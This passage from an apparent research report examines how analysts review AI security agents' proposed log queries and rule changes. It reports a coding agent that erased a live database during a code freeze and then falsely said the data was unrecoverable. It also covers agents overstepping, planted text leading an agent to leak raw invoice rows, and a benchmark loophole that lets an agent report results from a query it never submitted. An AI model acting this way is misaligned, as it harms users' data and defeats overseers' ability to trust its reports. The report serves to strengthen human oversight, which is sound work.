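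Much of this is established practice for rules that people write. In Vermeer and colleagues' study, all the organisations that write their own rules test them on real traffic before release, and some require a second person to review them. In six of the 17 interviews, professionals asked for better documentation, such as a history of changes. None of these studies measured how many of an agent's bad proposals the full sequence would stop.

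### Pull request or direct write?

A pull request is a proposed change to code that colleagues can inspect, test and discuss before it takes effect. Some products have the agent submit rule changes as pull requests, others let it edit the rule directly, and the security vendor Panther offers both options.

According to Panther's *Detection Engine*, a product page, the company's AI traces each false positive to the rule that caused it and proposes a fix as a GitHub pull request if it can improve the rule. The reviewer gets a diff, a plain-language explanation and unit tests. GitHub also keeps earlier versions of the rule, so the team can restore one if needed. The page doesn't mention replaying attacks against the changed rule, so a team should add that check itself.

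This process begins with a false positive, so its proposals will tend to narrow rules. If an analyst closes a real attack as a false positive, the proposed fix may stop the rule from detecting that attack again. Panther says its customer Docker reduced false positives by 85%, but gives no figure for missed attacks.

The page also states that nothing deploys without human approval. However, Panther's published tool list for its AI includes `panther_ai_detections_write`, which creates or updates a detection rule directly. An update leaves the rule's on/off setting unchanged, so a change to an active rule presumably takes effect without a separate release. Another tool, `panther_ai_detections_author`, tests the code and returns errors, but the list doesn't say that the agent must use it first.

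Panther's agent has the same permissions as the person using it. An approval feature pauses the agent before sensitive actions and shows what it proposes to do. Customers should check that this feature covers the direct-write tool. Even if it does, one person approving a prompt is a weaker review than a pull request with automated tests and a second reader.

Elastic's *Supercharge Your SOC* describes the direct route with a coding agent. The agent investigates an attack through the text editor Notepad++, writes several detection rules and adds them to Elastic's security product. It tests the first two on data from an emulated attack and gets several hits. A later rule excludes folders that the agent considers harmless, which is the same kind of change as the Rollout exclusion. Hits on one attack don't show whether the rule would miss a different attack in those folders.

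The walkthrough describes no pull request, trial period or separate approval before the rules appear in the product, though it warns that coding agents work with real credentials and often with all the user's permissions. A team can enforce review by giving the agent permission to open pull requests but not to change live rules. An automated release process would then deploy only what a reviewer has approved.

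### How good are the rules that models write?

Like a valid query, a valid rule can still look for the wrong thing. *Sigma-Hunter* (2026) tested several models on 188 rule-writing tasks. Several wrote valid Sigma rules for the right kind of log, but the rules differed considerably in logic, completeness and how well they avoided matching harmless events. Another model graded the rules, so the scores are uncertain.

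*CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a harder task. They read a report about an attack, searched telemetry recorded from a staged version of it, and submitted a KQL query and a Sigma rule. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, with 65% based on the final detection and the rest on earlier steps. The best of 16 model configurations, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.637 over 50 tasks. Across all models, the average was 0.585 for attacks on Linux computers but only 0.282 for cloud attacks, which had several steps and left evidence in different logs. Each log covered one to three days, which is too short to show how many false alarms a rule would raise over months.

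Newer models score higher. Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, tested 26 models on the same tasks, and the best scored 0.74. They also changed the graders and raised the limit on agent messages from 70 to 300, so part of the difference may come from these changes. Under the original limit, an agent that ran out of messages scored zero even for steps it had already completed. Raising the limit alone increased one model's score from 0.51 to 0.62.

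Garg and colleagues point out that the benchmark grades a query by the result rows the agent reports, without running the query. An agent could therefore submit one query and report the results of another. A reviewer who relies on test results supplied by the agent runs the same risk, so the review software should run the submitted rule itself.

*Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger, Filar and colleagues, 2025) compared rules written by an AI agent with rules written by humans. The researchers all work at Sublime Security, an email security vendor, and tested the company's own agent. They removed one human-written rule at a time from the agent's reference material, gave the agent a malicious email that the rule would have caught, and asked it to write a replacement. The agent could test its drafts on past mail. The researchers then ran the human and agent rules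 on about 45,000 emails.

For the 11 rules with published results, the human versions made 3,345 correct detections and the agent's made 740, or 22% as many. The agent's rules also raised fewer false alarms, 16 compared with 66. The comparison favours the human authors because they designed their rules around many examples, while the agent saw only one. The agent's rule for emails impersonating Coinbase still found more malicious messages than the human rule, 116 compared with 33, but it raised 16 false alarms instead of two.

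The study's main score for a rule averages the share of its alerts that are correct and the share that are both correct and found by no other rule. Neither share accounts for the malicious emails that the rule misses. For fake voicemail notifications, the human-written rule found 304 malicious emails, raised 40 false alarms and scored 0.826. The agent's rule found six malicious emails, raised no false alarms and scored 0.917.

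## What should a proposal show the analyst?

An analyst can only object to what the proposal shows. The Elastic prompt described earlier leaves out the parameters, so nobody reading it could object to a ninety-day window. Elastic's own guide to approval gates asks for far more. The reviewer should learn, in this order:

1. what exactly they are deciding
2. which telemetry supports the proposal
3. which target and parameters the action will use
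4. what effect it should have and how far that effect reaches
5. what happens if they decline or do nothing

The list wasn't written for security work and doesn't mention cost. For a log search, the three core fields are the query, its cost and the reason for running it.

### The query and its scope

The analyst needs the full text of the query, copied from the call the software intercepted. The agent's summary can't replace it, because "check Dana's mail after the sign-in" could describe either a seven-day query or a ninety-day one.

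Reading KQL takes time, so the software should also list the tables, the time range and the people covered. It can read the tables and usually the dates from the query text. Identifying how many people are covered is harder, because the software has to count the accounts that match a filter such as "names that start with dana". A team could reasonably let such a count run without approval if the team wrote the count query itself. Counts that the agent writes need more care, because even a number can reveal something private, such as whether Dana wrote to a particular clinic.

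The proposal should also give the dates of the oldest and newest records in each table. If the agent's query covers 90 days but the table holds only 30, the analyst can see before approving it that an empty result would not rule out activity in the missing 60 days.

Showing how a proposed query differs from the last approved one saves the analyst reading. If the analyst has just approved a seven-day search of Dana's mail and the agent now proposes a 90-day search that no longer names her, the comparison should highlight both changes. But the agent might instead widen the search from seven days to 14, then 30, then 90, and each change may look modest, so the software should also compare the query with the first one approved in the investigation. A rule change needs its own comparison, along with the backtest and attack replay described in the previous section.

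### What will the search cost?

A dry run validates a query or estimates its cost without running it. Google's BigQuery offers free dry runs. The engine works out which tables, columns and date partitions the query would read and adds up their stored size. Multiplying that total by the price per gigabyte gives the estimate.

PostgreSQL and Snowflake have an `EXPLAIN` command that returns the engine's plan and estimates for a query without running it. PostgreSQL's `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` does run the query, so the approval software must not treat it as a dry run.

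Microsoft's hunting tool rates a query's use of resources only after the query has run, which is too late for an approver. A team can make its own estimate before the query runs by multiplying each table's average daily volume by the number of days the query covers. For the broad Dana query, that gives the 108 gigabytes and $0.54 in the earlier table.

These estimates can be wrong in several ways:

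- BigQuery can sort a table by a column such as the user, and then skip most of it when a query names one person. It doesn't know in advance how much it can skip, so the dry run gives an upper limit. A search for Dana alone can look as expensive as a search for everybody.
- For data stored outside BigQuery, the estimate may be a lower limit, sometimes zero.
- PostgreSQL predicts row counts from stored statistics, which may be out of date. An average daily volume has the same weakness after a sudden rise in logging.
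- The number of gigabytes read says little about the work that follows, such as the billions of pairs that the broad Dana query may build.

The proposal should state whether the cost figure is exact, a limit or a guess. The 54-cent estimate is useful mainly as a sign that the search is much larger than the question requires.

### Expected rows, private fields and a narrower search

An expected row count can show that a query is too broad. If people at Dana's firm sign in and send mail at an even rate over an eight-hour day, each person produces close to 50 matching pairs a day. The broad query would then return about 9 million rows and the trimmed one about 350.

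If a search is expected to return zero results, it may contain a mistake such as the `LocalIP` filter described earlier, though zero may also be correct because nothing happened. An exact count reads much of the same data as the search itself, so the team pays nearly double where a data store charges by the gigabyte. An estimate from past volumes is cheaper and usually good enough.

The software can identify private fields by comparing the query's columns with a list the team maintains. For the broad query, it would flag `Subject` and `RecipientEmailAddress`. A query without a `project` line to select columns may return all of them, so the warning should cover every private column in the table.

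Finally, the proposal should offer a narrower search where one exists. Software can generate simple versions by shortening the time window, removing a column of private data or replacing rows with counts. It can't determine whether the narrower search still answers the question, so the agent can argue that point and the analyst decides.

### Which fields should the agent write?

Letting the agent describe its own action is risky. The UT Austin lecture slides *Authorization you build* describe a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent on the Replit platform erased a live database during a code freeze. The agent then claimed that the data could not be recovered, but restoring it worked. No person had seen the exact change before it ran, and the agent's account was the only record.

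*Vetoable AgentToolPreExecuteEvent and annotation-driven pre-tool confirmation via elicitation*, a design proposal for the Drupal website software, takes the wording of the confirmation message from the tool's trusted definition and never from the model's output. The screen can show the tool call's exact arguments beside this message. The maintainers had not yet approved the design, so it is not evidence of how well this approach works.

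For log searches, the division could look like this:

| Field | Who produces it | How it can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst's original request | Software copies it | A vague request fits many queries |
| Query text, tables and time range | Software, from the intercepted call | The query may call a stored function that reads other tables |
| People covered and expected rows | Software, from fixed counts or past volumes | Past volumes may not fit this search |
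| Cost | Software, from a dry run or daily volumes | It may be only an upper or lower limit |
| Private fields | Software, from the team's list | Private text can appear in a column that isn't on the list |
| The question and what each result would mean | Agent | The query may not answer that question |
| Evidence | Agent selects it, software links to the records | The agent can leave out records that point the other way |
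| Narrower search | Software or agent | It may miss the event that matters |

The agent still writes the query. The software can only guarantee that the analyst sees the real one.

### Should the analyst read the agent's reasons?

In Claude Code, the model that approves actions sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's own prose and the tool results. The prose could lead the model to a bad decision, for instance if the agent claimed that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. Tool results may contain prompt injections.

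When Anthropic included the agent's messages and tool results, the reviewer did worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less chance to influence the reviewer. It added the messages and results at the same time, so either one, or simply the extra length, may have caused the decline. It published no figures for this comparison.

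The reviewer let the fewest dangerous actions through when shown only the tool calls, but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. That is a good reason to put the analyst's original request at the top of every proposal.

The finding concerns a model reviewing a coding agent, and a security analyst's task is different. Anthropic's reviewer mainly decides whether the user authorised an action. The analyst also has to decide whether a query can answer the agent's question, so they need to know what that question is. They can't tell from the text of the Dana query whether the agent is looking for forged invoices or stolen attachments, and a one-hour limit might suit only one of those searches. Anthropic's reviewer also gives up some information about where values come from, so if the agent names a job that the user never mentioned, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found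 it in a search or made it up.

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* takes the opposite position to Anthropic's. It describes showing reviewers only the proposed action as a mistake that turns review into a formality, and recommends also showing them the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences. The guidance cites no experiment on whether showing the reasoning helps.

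A compromise is to limit the rationale to three short entries: the question the query answers, the evidence that prompted it, and the result that would change the conclusion. The third is especially useful against a false all-clear, because the agent has to write a claim the analyst can dispute, such as "no mail within an hour would clear the account."

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

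None of the experiments below tested security analysts approving queries. Most participants were crowd workers, students or professionals in other fields, so the results apply only partly to analysts.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) predates current language models. In its experiments, about 100 crowd workers per condition judged product reviews or answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with advice from an AI. Adding an explanation gave no significant gain in accuracy over showing the AI's confidence. Explaining only the recommended answer improved accuracy when the advice was right, but reduced it on beer reviews and the LSAT when the advice was wrong.

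In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), an AI suggested the exit from a maze, and some participants also saw its route highlighted as an explanation. The highlighted route reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions in the largest mazes, but not in the small or medium ones. The researchers propose that people check an explanation when doing so takes much less effort than solving the problem themselves.

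By that logic, a link to the sign-in record should help an analyst more than four paragraphs of reasoning. But whenever the AI in the study was wrong, its route visibly went through a wall, whereas an agent's rationale for a bad query can be coherent.

More recent studies use explanations written by language models. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates exam problems too hard for them to solve, along with an AI's answer, which was wrong half the time. The participants were in a similar position to an analyst who can't read KQL. The last column below is calculated from the published rates.

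| What participants saw with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 61% | about 54% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | about 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | about 47% |

The argument in favour made people more willing to accept any answer. Showing arguments on both sides did better, but each group had only 25 people and saw 100 wrong answers in total, so a gap of seven points could be due to chance. The paper is also inconsistent. According to its introduction, one-sided explanations raised false trust (the share of accepted answers that were wrong) above the level without an explanation, but in its results false trust was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation.

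*Confirmation bias* (2025) offers some support for showing the analyst both sides. In an exploratory analysis, participants who saw arguments for each of two answers were more accurate when the model's guess was wrong. An agent proposing a query could similarly include the best reason not to run it.

Explanations can also help people judge an AI's answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also used LSAT questions, with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Participants who saw only the AI's answer corrected 27.5% of its errors. Those who also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT-5 corrected 47.5% and accepted more of the AI's right answers. On visual puzzles, however, an explanation raised people's confidence but not their accuracy.

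Checking a query is closer to answering an LSAT question, since both involve following an argument in text. But an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, while whether a query is wrong often depends on the data in the tables. The LSAT comparison also had only 20 people per condition.

Persuasive wording in a proposal seems to do little good. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on the AI without making them more accurate, and persuasive explanations led to longer and more variable decision times. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models persuaded people of false answers to science questions. Participants relied less on an adviser with a poor record when they had outside feedback. A security team may not get such feedback on a false all-clear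 for months, if ever.

Giving analysts access to the evidence is more promising. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking study in which participants could click to open two evidence passages. In that study, explanations did not increase over-reliance, and participants often used the passages to recognise persuasive but misleading explanations. A proposal should likewise link each claim to the log record that supports it.

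### Can people spot a mistake in a generated query?

Even people who know that a query is wrong often fail to fix it. In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024), 26 people, nine of them novices, tried to repair faulty SQL queries written by models that predate today's agents. They succeeded 55% of the time when they edited the query directly, 56% with a step-by-step explanation, 60% with a diagram and 53% with a chatbot. These differences could easily be due to chance. Across all methods, they fixed 73% of easy queries and 30% of hard ones.

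An approver's job is easier because they can reject a query without repairing it, but also harder because nobody has told them that the query contains a mistake.

Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, compared checking generated SQL with writing it by hand. Twenty people who knew SQL each worked through 12 questions. Those using a tool built on GPT-4o were 31% faster but answered 46% correctly, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own queries. The gap in accuracy could be chance (p = 0.08), and it narrows to 14 points when one session in which the tool kept timing out is excluded. Most wrong answers came from queries that ran without an error and returned a plausible table. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but the remaining ones may be no easier to spot.

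Seeing the data seems to help analysts catch mistakes. Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, watched 22 professionals at a software company check AI-written analyses. They began 41 of 52 checks by reading the AI's explanation or code, and often turned to the data once they noticed a possible problem. One analysis of top-rated Nivea products had left out the brand "Nivea Men", and a participant found the omission by looking through the product table. Another participant relied on the AI's explanation and code, formed the wrong expectation of the result, and approved a wrong answer because it matched that expectation.

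An analyst who must approve a query before it runs can't see its results. The software can partly make up for this by listing the values in each column the query filters on. If the agent filters on `Country == "France"` but the table stores `FR`, the analyst can spot the mistake in the list before the query runs and returns nothing.

It could also show intermediate results, as *SQLucid* (2024) does alongside editable explanations of each step. The tool's developers found in a 30-person study that it made people faster and more accurate. Ipeirotis and Zheng give its accuracy as 85%, compared with 56% and 67% for two earlier tools. In an approval gate, though, real intermediate results would expose the data that the analyst is deciding whether to release, so the software should use made-up sample rows instead.

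A better layout alone may not help analysts judge proposals more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a screen that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A team that tries a new proposal screen should therefore plant some bad queries and count how many are approved, because analysts' opinions of the screen won't reveal this.

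### Approval for one exact text

The software must run exactly the text the analyst approved. UT Austin's slides show how to enforce this, using the example of publishing a school quiz.

The software computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the prepared action changes. The approval record stores the digest, the approver's identity, an expiry time 15 minutes later and a code that works only once. Just before the action runs, the software recomputes the digest and refuses to run the action if the digest differs, the approval has expired or someone has already used the code. If the analyst edits the query, the software must compute the digest from the edited version, so that changing `7d` to `70d` afterwards would invalidate the approval.

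The slides also call for a second check of the conditions the person relied on, and log searches need this because the same text can have different effects:

- `ago(90d)` counts back from the moment the query runs. If the analyst approves it at 9:00 and it runs at 14:00, the window has moved by five hours. Fixed dates avoid this.
- A query can call a stored function or read a list of accounts that somebody has since changed. The digest should cover those too.
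- The same text may reach more data under different credentials, so the approval should name the tool and the account it uses.
- For a rule change, the live rule must still be the version that the analyst compared with the new one. Otherwise the agent's edit could overwrite a colleague's fix.

AWS allows standing approvals for routine operations, but wants each one limited to a specific command, parameter shape or resource. Elastic's "Once" setting, described earlier, has no such limit.

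### A poor and a good proposal for Dana's mail

Here is a poor proposal for the original ninety-day query:

> **The agent wants to use `search_logs`.**
>
> Reason: To determine whether Dana Reyes's account is compromised, I need to compare sign-ins with outgoing mail. This is a routine, read-only check.
>
> Allow | Deny

The analyst can see little more than that the agent wants to look at mail. The reason mentions only Dana, so the analyst could think the query searches one person's mail, when it covers all 2,000 employees. "Read-only" is true but irrelevant to privacy and to whether the query can find a forged invoice.

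A better proposal starts with a better query:

```kusto
EmailEvents
| where Timestamp between (datetime(2026-11-05T10:00:00Z) .. datetime(2026-11-12T10:00:00Z))
| where SenderFromAddress =~ "dana.reyes@example.com"
| project Timestamp, RecipientEmailAddress, AttachmentCount
```

It retrieves a week of mail from Dana's address, including two days after the odd sign-in, with no one-hour limit and no subject lines. The `=~` ignores capital letters, so it also matches `Dana.Reyes@example.com`. The software shows this text in full, followed by these fields:

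| Field | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Find out whether somebody else is using Dana Reyes's account | Analyst |
| Records available | 14 August to 12 November, 09:52 UTC | Software |
| People covered | 1 of 2,000 | Software |
| Change since last approved query | Same person and week, adds the mail table | Software |
| Cost | 7 GB, about $0.04, estimated from daily volume | Software |
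| Expected rows | About 140, estimated from average mail per person | Software |
| Private fields | Recipient addresses | Software |
| Approval | This text only, once, until 10:15 UTC | Software |
| Question | Did the account write to unusual recipients after the foreign sign-in? | Agent |
| Evidence | Sign-in on 10 November at 08:40 UTC, with a link to the record | Agent |
| What would change the conclusion | Mail to an unfamiliar outside address would suggest an intruder. Finding none would not clear the account, because an intruder may only have read mail or used a shared mailbox. | Agent |
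| Narrower search | Count mail by recipient domain. This would hide a new contact at a familiar company. | Agent |

If the agent had submitted the ninety-day query through the same form, the analyst would have read a request about one employee and seen below it that the query covered 2,000 people and about 9 million rows, including everyone's subject lines.

With the better query, the analyst can focus on whether the search is sufficient. An intruder could have set up a rule that forwards Dana's incoming mail to an outside address, and this query isn't designed to find such a rule. The analyst can approve the query and ask the agent to check Dana's mailbox rules next.

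## How often do reviewers catch a bad proposal?

In the largest published test, a coding study, paid testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands that an AI agent appeared to propose. No published study appears to have measured how often security analysts catch bad queries or rule changes. In the closest experiment, analysts caught about half of the wrong AI verdicts they were given on emails.

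### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic reported 93% in March 2026. These rates don't show that users are rubber-stamping, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of proposals if 97% were fine.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals and 30 of them are bad. One analyst reads them all and rejects exactly those 30. Another rejects 30 at random and catches, on average, about one bad proposal. Both have an approval rate of 97%, but the first has a catch rate of 100% and the second about 3%.

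If a team knows how many proposals were bad, the approval rate sets an upper limit on the catch rate. For example, if 100 of 1,000 proposals were bad and a reviewer rejected 30 in total, the reviewer caught at most 30% of the bad ones. But a team rarely knows how many were bad, since it would have to find the bad proposals that its reviewers approved. The practical way to measure a catch rate is to plant proposals known to be bad and count how many the reviewers block.

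Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through by reflex, though it grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. But it also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The 39% isn't a catch rate either, since users may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

The 97% also leaves out commands that run without a permission prompt, so a reviewer has no chance to stop the dangerous ones. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without approval each time, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

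### One dangerous command per session

For its August 2026 study, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

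The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. With a sample this large, chance accounts for only about two percentage points either way. Claude Code's automatic reviewer, described earlier, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people blocked only six that it had allowed. The remaining cells of this table follow from those figures:

| | Automatic reviewer blocked | Automatic reviewer allowed | Total |
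|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a block by either the person or the automatic reviewer stops a command, the two together stop 943 of 1,053 commands (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the automatic reviewer alone. People were less likely to catch the commands that the automatic reviewer missed (5%) than those it blocked (15%). The combined figure assumes that people would review just as carefully if they knew that software was checking too.

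People also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked only about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic reviewer's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers got past 50 prompts, so the 5% may come from a much smaller group.

### How far does the 13.6% apply?

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to explain why it was making the automatic reviewer the default. The post doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the software blocked during the study. Without that figure, a high catch rate is hard to interpret, because a reviewer that blocked everything would catch every bad command. In the company's March tests, the automatic reviewer blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees'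 agents.

The testers had no project of their own to protect. A developer might look harder at a command that could delete their own work, and an analyst might look harder at a query on their employer's mail. But the testers also knew somebody was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. The study can't separate these effects.

The difference in material may matter more. A shell command that deletes a directory looks dangerous to anyone who knows the command. But the ninety-day search of everybody's mail looks much like the seven-day search of Dana's, and a query that produces a false all-clear may contain nothing suspicious. Analysts could therefore do worse than the testers on such proposals, though they could also do better because spotting unusual activity in technical text is their job.

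The same caution applies to the 89% figure. In March, Anthropic tested the automatic reviewer on 52 actions in which a real agent had overstepped, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. Anthropic has since strengthened it. Neither the 89% nor the 17% comes from log searches.

Anthropic wrote in its March post that the automatic reviewer was no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and in its August post it still recommended that users review such changes themselves. The 13.6% figure comes from people working through routine prompts, so it doesn't show what a person would catch after setting aside ten minutes for a single change.

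### Does manual approval lead to more harm in real use?

Anthropic also compared real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions, which came from accounts that allow the company to use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 means harm on the level of deleting rows from a live database.

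Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action at severity level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automatic reviewer. Manual sessions had the higher rate at every severity level the company tested.

This fits the experiment but is weaker evidence. Users chose their own mode, and those who approve by hand may do riskier work or use older settings. The percentages also count only flagged sessions, and the post doesn't explain what triggers a flag. If a blocked action can trigger one, the automatic group would include more sessions in which the harm never happened, which would lower its rate. A model did the grading, so any errors it makes more often on one kind of session would also distort the gap between the groups.

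### Experiments in which people caught about half or more

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested people who don't work in software. In one of the study's three groups, 34 people approved or denied each of 18 actions that an agent proposed during a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The participants blocked 59.6% of these and let through 94.1% of the actions the task required.

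The catch rate varied widely by action. Only 4 of the 34 people stopped the agent from calling the airport to confirm a flight, while 27 stopped it from announcing publicly that the user was travelling. Many people would welcome the phone call, so approving it poses little danger. Excluding the call, the catch rate is 67.6%.

Two of the seven actions only read data, as a log search does. One was to read recent bank transactions and the other was to read private messages, and 12 of the 34 participants approved each. This is some evidence that people object to unnecessary reading when the prompt describes the private data in plain words.

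*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the design of the approval prompt made a large difference. Each of 80 volunteers judged 12 requests from an agent, six of them bad. In one example, the user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

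Each of four groups saw a different prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests blocked | Good requests blocked | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool arguments | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's instruction and a log in time order | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

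The gap between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, participants approved 22 of 80 bad requests whose harm depended on earlier steps. A security agent can make the same kind of request when it copies query results into a summary and later asks to post the summary.

These catch rates are three to six times as high as in Anthropic's study. The tests differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study and seven of the 18 in Yan's were bad, and judging requests was the participants' main task. The coding testers in Anthropic's study saw one dangerous command in a whole session of other work. An analyst whose agent usually proposes sensible queries is probably in a situation more like that of the coding testers.

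### What happens when security analysts get wrong AI advice?

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested an AI agent from his employer, Microsoft, with 167 professional security analysts. Each analyst sorted 25 emails that Microsoft staff had reported as suspicious. A control group of 52 worked without the agent, while another 56 saw its verdict on each email and could open its explanation.

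The agent had judged every email in the original collection correctly, so Bono created errors by reversing its verdict on some emails and attaching an explanation that fitted the content. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email with the verdict "not malicious" and one harmless email with the verdict "malicious". Bono told the analysts who saw verdicts that about 80% of the "malicious" verdicts and 95% of the "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

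| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts correct without the agent | Analysts correct with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 52% | 46% |
| Malicious | Not malicious (wrong) | 83% | 54% |

The first and third differences could be due to chance. Bono concludes that analysts don't rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts, and the table supports him. But the last row shows that analysts did defer to the agent when it wrongly called malicious emails harmless. They missed 46% of these emails, compared with 17% on their own.

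Part of that increase may come from the order of the emails. Analysts with the agent first saw the emails it had marked as malicious, so the wrongly cleared one always came later, among 19 harmless emails. The control group saw its emails in random order. A third group had the same sorted queue without the verdicts, which could separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but the paper gives no figures for that group's performance on the wrongly cleared emails.

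If the agent calls 1,000 emails harmless and has the 95% accuracy that the analysts were told about, 50 of those emails are malicious. At the rates in the table, analysts with the agent would raise about 200 fewer false alarms than those without it, but would miss 23 malicious emails instead of about nine.

Bono uses the same results to argue that analysts gain little by checking emails the agent has cleared, because they usually agree with it. Microsoft's product already closes those emails without review. Yet in this example the analysts would catch 27 of the 50 malicious emails, and without review all 50 would go unread. Whether that justifies reading 1,000 emails depends on how much harm one missed email could do.

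This is the best available measurement of how analysts rely on an AI agent, but only indirect evidence about approving queries. The analysts could look at the email itself, whereas an approver has to judge a query before seeing any results. Their task was closer to reviewing a completed investigation in which the agent reports that it found nothing.

In a smaller experiment, reported in *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 58 participants judged emails or network traffic with help from a language model. After advice from the model, participants corrected a wrong answer in 28 cases and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in eight. They ignored correct advice in another 14 cases. In the email task, they were more likely to accept advice that sounded definite. None of the participants in the network traffic task were professional analysts, and the models, Llama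 2 and GPT-4, are now old.

### Field studies show use, not errors caught

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 requests that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 over ten months. The analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of requests. In most, they asked what a command does or how to improve a piece of writing. The researchers conclude that analysts kept the decisions for themselves.

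But an analyst who asks only for an explanation can still rely on a wrong one. If the model describes a malicious command as routine maintenance, the analyst may close the case without asking for a verdict. Singh and colleagues had no data on whether the answers or the investigations were accurate. GPT-4 had no access to the company's systems, so it could not propose a search for anyone to approve.

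Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, studied a setting closer to the one this report covers. They built an agent for a university SOC that searches logs by itself with read-only tools and drafts a report for the analyst. Over four months of voluntary use, analysts reused its output in more than 90% of the closing reports for cases where they had consulted it.

That number has the same weakness as the 97%. If nearly all the agent's reports were sound, careful analysts would reuse nearly all of them. The researchers tried not to disrupt the SOC's work and considered controlled experiments there infeasible, so the reuse figure can't provide a catch rate. They found that analysts adopted the output more readily when it was easy to verify, but this doesn't show how many errors the analysts found.

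### How many harmful proposals would get through?

A low catch rate matters more when an agent makes many proposals. Suppose an agent makes 200 proposals a day and one in 400 is harmful (both numbers are invented). It would make 73,000 proposals a year, about 182 of them harmful. At a catch rate of 13.6%, reviewers would stop about 25 of the harmful proposals and approve about 157.

The approval rate would hardly reveal the problem, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.75% of these proposals and a reviewer who never rejects anything would approve 100%. If the team approved 97%, it would reject 2,190 proposals a year, only about 25 of them harmful.

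The next table varies the volume, the share of harmful proposals and the catch rate. The 5% and 13.6% figures come from Anthropic's testers. The 54% figure comes from Bono's analysts in cases where the agent wrongly called an email harmless. None of these figures comes from a test of log queries.

| Proposals a day | Share harmful | Harmful a year | Stopped at 5% | Stopped at 13.6% | Stopped at 54% |
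|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 400 | 46 | 2 | 6 | 25 |
| 200 | 1 in 4,000 | 18 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 200 | 1 in 400 | 182 | 9 | 25 | 99 |
| 200 | 1 in 40 | 1,825 | 91 | 248 | 986 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 400 | 912 | 46 | 124 | 493 |

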